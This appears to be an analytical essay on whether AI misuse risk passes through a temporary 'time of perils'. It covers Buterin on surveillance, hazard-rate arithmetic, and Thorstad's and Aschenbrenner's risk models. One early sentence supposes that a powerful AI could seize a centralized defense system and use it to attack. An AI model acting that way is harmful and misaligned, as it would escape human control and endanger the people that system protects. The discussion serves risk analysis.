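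Vitalik Buterin objects that universal surveillance requires one power that dominates the world. Without one, each country would have to let its rivals watch its citizens and soldiers, and most would see that as a threat. He adds that a powerful AI could take over a centralized defense system and use it to attack. He therefore wants protection to come mainly from making potential targets harder to hurt.

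Recent cases support his worry. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage found flaws in camera-streaming services and gained access to people's live video. A worldwide network of wearable cameras would be a far more valuable target. The same report covers surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. Bloomberg reports that the Chinese official whom ChatGPT refused to help was part of what OpenAI called a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

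Buterin's preference for defense over surveillance is persuasive wherever a good defense exists. An air filter in a school, for example, can't be turned against the children. But there may be no way to protect the targets of mirror bacteria or an easily built nuclear weapon, so someone would have to stop the attacker. Buterin says little about how to do that. He shows that surveillance has serious harms, but not that every threat has a less harmful solution.

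Narrower monitoring would avoid some of these drawbacks. Authorities could use AI to monitor orders for DNA, explosives or the building blocks of mirror life without monitoring people's conversations. AI could detect when a buyer splits an order among ten companies, a pattern that no company would see on its own. Countries could also build and inspect such a system together so that no one country controlled it.

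Determined buyers would still try to get around this kind of monitoring. The procurement manager in Moscow, for example, planned to send European goods through companies in China and Hong Kong to hide their destination. Like other controls on materials, monitoring would work much better for mirror molecules than for drone parts.

### Whether protection would arrive in time

Work on alignment may itself make the danger arrive sooner. Nielsen's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano began developing the method in the mid-2010s. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and the method made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass audience. ChatGPT's success helped start a race to build more powerful AI. Nielsen expects later improvements in alignment to have the same effect.

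The example is good evidence that alignment research can speed up AI. It doesn't show by how much, because companies would have had strong reasons to make their chatbots pleasant even if nobody had worried about safety. Nielsen thinks people who care about safety should mostly strengthen institutions and defenses outside the AI companies, though he doesn't want developers to leave AI unaligned.

The harm from faster AI progress depends on what is slowing the defenders down. If better alignment brought every AI capability forward by a year, attackers would get their tools a year sooner, but a waterworks halfway through replacing its equipment would finish no earlier. For software that updates itself overnight, faster progress might do no harm.

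Nielsen sees a reason for hope in history. Someone in 5000 BCE who learned that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power would probably have predicted ruin, but people developed the rule of law and democracy. They had thousands of years to do it, though, and Nielsen doubts that governance will improve fast enough this time.

AI policing and any defenses that AI invents have to be in place before the worst attacks. One of Rethink Priorities' premises is that other dangers do not destroy humanity before aligned AI exists. But suppressing misuse also requires governments to pass laws, connect databases and persuade other countries to join. Meanwhile, if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind at hacking, criminals could soon have a model that hacks nearly as well as the one that helps the police.

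Refusals, bans and delayed releases are most useful during those months, while defenders still have better models than most attackers do.

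## How much risk accumulates before the danger falls

The most dangerous years don't necessarily contribute most of the total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe starts at 2% a year and shrinks by a fifth every year. The total chance over all future years is then about 10%. Adding a constant risk of 0.2% a year brings the total over a century to about 26%, most of it from the constant risk.

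### Adding up yearly risks

To get through ten years without a catastrophe, the world has to get through each year in turn. The chance of doing so is the product of the yearly chances, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in $T$ years is

$$P(T) = 1-(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_T)$$

where $h_t$ is the hazard rate in year $t$. A constant 1% a year gives about 10% over 10 years and 39% over 50. It doesn't reach 50% because some of the bad years would come after a first catastrophe had already happened.

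| Yearly hazard (invented) | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 10% | 39% | 63% | Certain |
| 2%, shrinking by a fifth each year | 9% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, plus a constant 0.2% | 10% | 18% | 26% | Certain |
| 0.2%, constant | 2% | 10% | 18% | Certain |

If $H$ is the sum of the yearly hazards and each hazard is small, the total chance of a catastrophe is about $1-e^{-H}$. For the hazard that shrinks by a fifth each year, $H$ is 0.02 divided by 0.2, or 0.1, which gives about 10%.

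Whether lowering the peak or the residual risk helps more depends on the time horizon. In the third row, halving the initial 2% cuts the ten-year risk from about 10% to 6%, while halving the constant 0.2% barely changes it. Over a century, halving the initial 2% cuts the total risk from 26% to 22%, while halving the constant 0.2% cuts it to 18%.

Nobody knows the real annual hazard, and averaging different guesses can overstate the long-term risk. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 2% every year or 0.1% every year. The chance of catastrophe over a century is 87% in the first case and 10% in the second, so the overall chance is about 48%. Using the average hazard of 1.05% for every year gives 65%, which is too high because each year without a catastrophe makes the lower hazard more likely.

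### One window after another

Even if every defense eventually works, new threats can keep the cumulative risk rising. Ten successive threats, each with a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe before defenses end the danger, have a combined chance of $1-0.97^{10}$, or about 26%. That is as much as in the century with a constant residual risk, even though the danger from each threat ends completely.

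The total would be much lower if each success made the next window less dangerous. If each window carried a third less risk than the one before, the combined risk would never exceed about 9%, no matter how many windows there were. Air filters could reduce the risk from later airborne pathogens in this way, but a patch for one software flaw usually doesn't protect against another.

### What an unlimited future requires

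Any constant yearly risk, however small, makes a catastrophe certain eventually, and so does a risk that falls too slowly. The chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is roughly $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the sum of the yearly risks, so it is above zero only if $H$ is finite.

For example, suppose the hazard in year $t$ is 2% divided by $t$, so it is 2% in the first year and 1% in the second. The hazard falls toward zero, but its sum over the years grows without limit. The chance of catastrophe is about 10% after a century and 25% after a million years, and it eventually approaches 100%. If the hazard is instead 2% divided by $t^2$, the chance of catastrophe never exceeds about 3%.

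Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that a catastrophe is avoidable only if the risk eventually starts falling and keeps falling. Stopping all technological progress would not achieve this, because today's dangers would remain indefinitely. *Summary*, a forum post about a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, reports that the risk of extinction would have to be around one or two in a million per century for humanity to have even a tiny chance of surviving another billion years.

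People deciding what to do about AI misuse don't need the risk to fall fast enough for humanity to survive indefinitely. An annual risk that starts at 2% and falls in inverse proportion to time dooms humanity in the very long run, but almost anyone planning for the next hundred years would prefer it to a constant 1%.

### From Parfit and Sagan to Ord

The idea of a time of perils comes from writers worried about human extinction. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. If humanity could have a very long future, a brief period that determines whether it does is extremely important. Parfit later called the present the "hinge of history".

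The astronomer Carl Sagan introduced the phrase "time of perils" in the 1990s. He imagined intelligent beings on many planets discovering science and quickly building technologies that could destroy them. Some limit their use of these technologies and survive, while others perish.

In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, at one in six by 2100. That is roughly 0.2% a year if spread evenly. *High risk, low reward*, the later version of Thorstad's main paper on the subject, lists two other high estimates. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilization a 50% chance of collapsing by 2100, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction. These estimates cover every kind of danger, including misaligned AI and nuclear war, so they can't be used as estimates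 of misuse risk.

### Thorstad's model

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) shows that a high risk of extinction can make preventing extinction less valuable, rather than more valuable as people often assume, because a future full of danger is probably short.

The simplest version of his model gives every century the same value, $v$, and the same risk of extinction, $r$. The expected value of the future is then $v(1-r)/r$. If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life, but if the risk is 0.1%, the future is worth 999 centuries.

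Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a tenth. If the risk was 20%, the cut adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, and surviving is worth five centuries, counting the current one. If the risk was 2%, the cut adds only 0.2 points, but surviving is worth fifty centuries. The benefit is a tenth of a century in both cases.

To represent a time of perils, Thorstad adds two numbers. The high risk $r$ lasts for $N$ centuries and then drops to $r_l$. If $f$ is the fraction by which somebody cuts this century's risk, the value of the cut is

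$$f v\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + f r (1-r)^{N-1}\, v\,\frac{1-r_l}{r_l}$$

The first term is never worth more than one century. The second term, the value of reaching the safe period, can be very large. The table shows some of Thorstad's results, in centuries of human life, for cutting a 20% risk by a tenth.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
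|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Preventing extinction now is therefore extraordinarily valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. *High risk, low reward* compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving to live a long life and should spend a lot on safety. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they may as well enjoy the time they have.

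Thorstad doubts that the later risk will be low enough. High estimates of risk rest on the destructive power of new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful. Anyone who expects the risk to fall has to explain why people will learn to manage it.

This challenge applies to misuse too, but the window hypothesis requires a smaller fall in risk than the argument Thorstad criticizes. If misuse risk fell from 20% to 1% per century, the window hypothesis would be true, yet the cut would be worth only 1.6 centuries in Thorstad's table. A company could therefore be right that the danger from its models will pass, even if Thorstad is right that preventing extinction is less valuable than many philosophers think.

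### Growing wiser

Sagan and Ord both blamed the risk on power growing faster than wisdom, which suggests that the danger will end when wisdom catches up. Thorstad replies that neither explains what wisdom is, why it should increase dramatically, or how it would reduce the risk so much.

Thorstad tests the idea on two virtues that Ord hopes humanity will acquire, unity and patience. A country with 5% of the world's population bears a twentieth of the harm from a global catastrophe, so a united world would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent one as that country has. As for patience, governments can appoint officials to speak for future generations, but Thorstad expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

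The criticism of unity is weaker than it looks, because twenty times as much reason to act can reduce the risk by far more than a factor of twenty if success depends on everyone taking part. A ban on mirror life might reduce that risk almost to zero if every capable country enforces it, but achieve very little if one country ignores it.

A more serious problem with relying on wisdom to stop misuse is that making the average person wiser does not stop the rare person who wants to kill millions. Defenses can work without any general rise in wisdom. Passenger screening reduced hijackings in 1973, although people were presumably no wiser than the year before.

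### Growing richer

*Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner 2020) argues that wealth could end the time of perils. Thorstad calls this "probably the best argument" for the hypothesis. As people get richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives and they have more to lose if they die, so they should become willing to spend more on safety. Some economists think pollution follows the same path, which they call an environmental Kuznets curve, rising while a country industrializes and falling once it is rich enough to care.

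In Aschenbrenner's model, one part of the economy makes consumer goods, $C$, and another makes safety, $S$. The hazard rate is

$$h_t = k\,C_t^{\epsilon}\,S_t^{-\beta}$$

where $k$ is a constant. If $\epsilon$ equals $\beta$, doubling both parts of the economy leaves the risk unchanged. If $\epsilon$ is larger, growth makes the world more dangerous unless a rising share of the economy goes to safety. Aschenbrenner shows that a society which divides its resources optimally will often raise that share quickly enough, unless $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\beta$.

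Thorstad objects that consumption doesn't cause the risks people worry about most. A terrorist becomes more dangerous when biology advances, not when other people buy more cars. Safety technology can also be dangerous. A system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one toward it, and work on defensive AI can likewise help attackers.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner designed their 2024 model to meet the first objection. In it, more advanced technology, $A$, directly raises the hazard:

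$$h_t = k\,A_t^{\alpha}\,x_t^{\beta}$$

Here $x$ is the share of possible consumption that people keep instead of giving up for safety. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 2. If technology doubles and people give up nothing, the hazard doubles. If they hold their consumption constant and put the entire gain into safety, $x$ halves and so does the hazard. At first, people in the model are too poor to give up anything, so the risk rises. Later they give up a growing share, and the risk falls.

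How fast the yearly hazard falls depends on how quickly the benefit people get from extra consumption shrinks. If there is a limit to how much consumption can improve their lives, the yearly hazards add up to a finite sum, and humanity has a chance of surviving forever. If satisfaction keeps growing with the logarithm of consumption, the hazard falls only in inverse proportion to time, and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

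The fall is also very slow. In the paper's simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today, peaks at just under 0.2% around 2050, and then declines. Eventually it falls by only 0.4% of its level each year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Humanity's chance of surviving forever in this simulation is about 65%. These numbers are illustrative, but people who expect misuse risk to fall within a decade need a faster mechanism than growing wealth, such as better software or AI that speeds up the economy enormously.

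Thorstad's other objection is harder to answer. Both models assume that society spends the right amount on safety, but every country would prefer others to pay for protection that benefits everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that policy may be far from optimal. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the risk from declining.

The evidence on how societies behave is mixed. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, points out that health has taken a rising share of research and that the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules has grown sharply since 1970. Scientists also respond quickly to emergencies. For example, about 5% of new papers published after May 2020 were about Covid. But most of this research produced knowledge and medicines, and most countries still did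 little to clean their indoor air, so being rich enough to afford such a project does not ensure that a country will carry it out.

### Settling other planets

Sagan thought every surviving civilization would have to settle space, because a single disaster could not then kill everyone. Thorstad replies that settling space mostly protects against natural disasters such as asteroid strikes. Ord put all natural risk over the next century at about one in ten thousand, out of a total risk of one in six. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning before a human-made danger reached them, but such settlements are many millennia away. Thorstad doubts that a Mars colony would be safe from a hostile superintelligence or from terrorists who had just killed everyone on Earth with a pathogen.

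He may be too pessimistic about the pathogen, because a trip to Mars takes months and an infected crew would usually fall ill before landing. But a colony would do almost nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophic misuse. An attack that killed a million people in Europe would be just as likely and just as deadly if a few thousand people lived on Mars.

Thorstad leaves aside the argument that AI will end the period of high risk, because it raises too many separate questions. This omission matters a lot when applying his conclusions to misuse, since the strongest reasons to expect the risk to fall quickly involve AI.

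### How surprising a fall would be

One reply to Thorstad is that a fall in risk wouldn't be especially surprising. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, so the risk of extinction must have been very low for most of that time. Anyone who thinks it is now 20% per century already believes it has jumped. It could now stay high or come down again, and it is not obvious that staying high should be the default assumption.

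This reply rebuts the claim that any fall in risk is improbable. But if large changes in risk are rare, the present level may well last. The argument about astronomical value also needs risk to fall quickly to a very low level, which is only one of many ways it could fall. Thorstad argues in an online discussion that it therefore matters which form of the hypothesis someone considers plausible. A person might give a 50% chance to some decline in risk and a far smaller chance to a ten-thousandfold decline within 200 years.

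His model also assumes that the later risk stays constant forever. If safety kept improving after the perils, the future could be much longer than his table implies. That would make reaching the safe period more valuable, but it gives no reason to expect that humanity will reach it.

### Staying in danger and moving through it

Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish two kinds of risk. State risk builds up as long as people remain in a dangerous condition. For example, once anyone can download a model that can guide them through making a pathogen, somebody may use it in any year until defenses are ready. Transition risk comes from the change itself, such as the release of a new hacking model that can find flaws nobody has searched for yet.

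If all the risk is state risk, moving faster along the same path reduces the total, because people spend less time at each dangerous stage. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), a newer version of the paper, concludes that the safest speed of technological progress is typically above zero and could easily be high.

Whether faster progress raises or lowers total transition risk depends on how sharply the yearly risk rises with speed. In the 2024 paper, the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, $\zeta$. If $\zeta$ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total stays the same. Doubling the speed lowers the total by 29% if $\zeta$ is 0.5 and raises it by 41% if $\zeta$ is 1.5.

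Nobody has measured $\zeta$ for AI misuse, but it is probably above 1 wherever the same few people handle every new threat. Open-source maintainers, for example, would fall further behind if they received two years' worth of flaw reports in one year than if the reports came at the usual pace.

The conclusion about state risk also depends on everything that affects the risk speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which technology makes the world more dangerous while protective measures improve on their own fixed schedule. Faster technological progress can then turn a finite total risk into an infinite one. A waterworks that can't replace its equipment any faster faces a similar problem.

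*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the distinction to a pause in AI development. In its baseline scenario, uninterrupted development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. State risk and transition risk contribute equally, and either alone would give a 50% chance. During a pause, the transition risk stops. The state risk continues but falls as researchers learn more about safety, and one year of research at the usual rate cuts all later hazards to about 36% of what they would have been. The result depends heavily on the rate of learning. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which uses a similar model, sets that rate to match a judgment about risk, not a measurement.

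These models cover AI catastrophes in general. A pause would not stop people from misusing open-weight models they had already downloaded, so its value against misuse would depend mostly on how many defenses people installed while it lasted.

### Catastrophes that people recover from

Thorstad's model counts only extinction, which can happen only once. An attack that killed a million people would also be a catastrophe, but it could happen again. If the risk of such an attack stayed at 1% a year for a century, there would be a 63% chance of at least one and a 26% chance of two or more.

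The first attack would probably change the danger from later ones. It might frighten governments into building defenses, as hijackers' threat to the Oak Ridge reactor hastened airport screening. It might also inspire imitators, as successful hijackings did, or leave hospitals and factories too damaged to cope with another attack.

A 2022 forecasting tournament provides some evidence about engineered pandemics. Clancy used its median forecasts to estimate the yearly chance of a genetically engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, within five years.

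| Forecasters | Yearly risk, 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | After 2050 | Total by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% | 4% |
| Subject experts | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% | 10% |

Both groups expected the risk to rise and then fall, as the window hypothesis predicts. But the superforecasters expected hardly any fall and placed more than half of the total risk after 2050, while the experts expected a sevenfold drop. The experts' drop was smaller, from 0.41% to 0.13%, when Clancy tried to remove scenarios in which AI transforms the economy or something else causes extinction.

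Clancy considers these figures weak evidence for a time of perils. Only 14 of the experts specialized in biosecurity, and most of the changes are small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. The tournament also took place before today's AI models existed. Clancy trusts the superforecasters more, partly because the participants most worried about AI also gave much higher odds of natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, which suggests they are pessimistic in general.

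Both the experts and the superforecasters thought extinction much less likely than a pandemic that humanity survives. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk of about 0.02% from engineered pathogens during the dangerous period, while the superforecasters' forecasts imply only 0.0002%. If these forecasts are right, the first engineered pandemic will probably leave most people alive and able to prepare for another. Clancy expects scientists to respond very quickly to the first one.

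A much larger catastrophe could make people repeat the dangerous period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine one that returns the world to the conditions of 1924. The yearly risk might be lower at first, but survivors would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and the dangerous years of biotechnology again.
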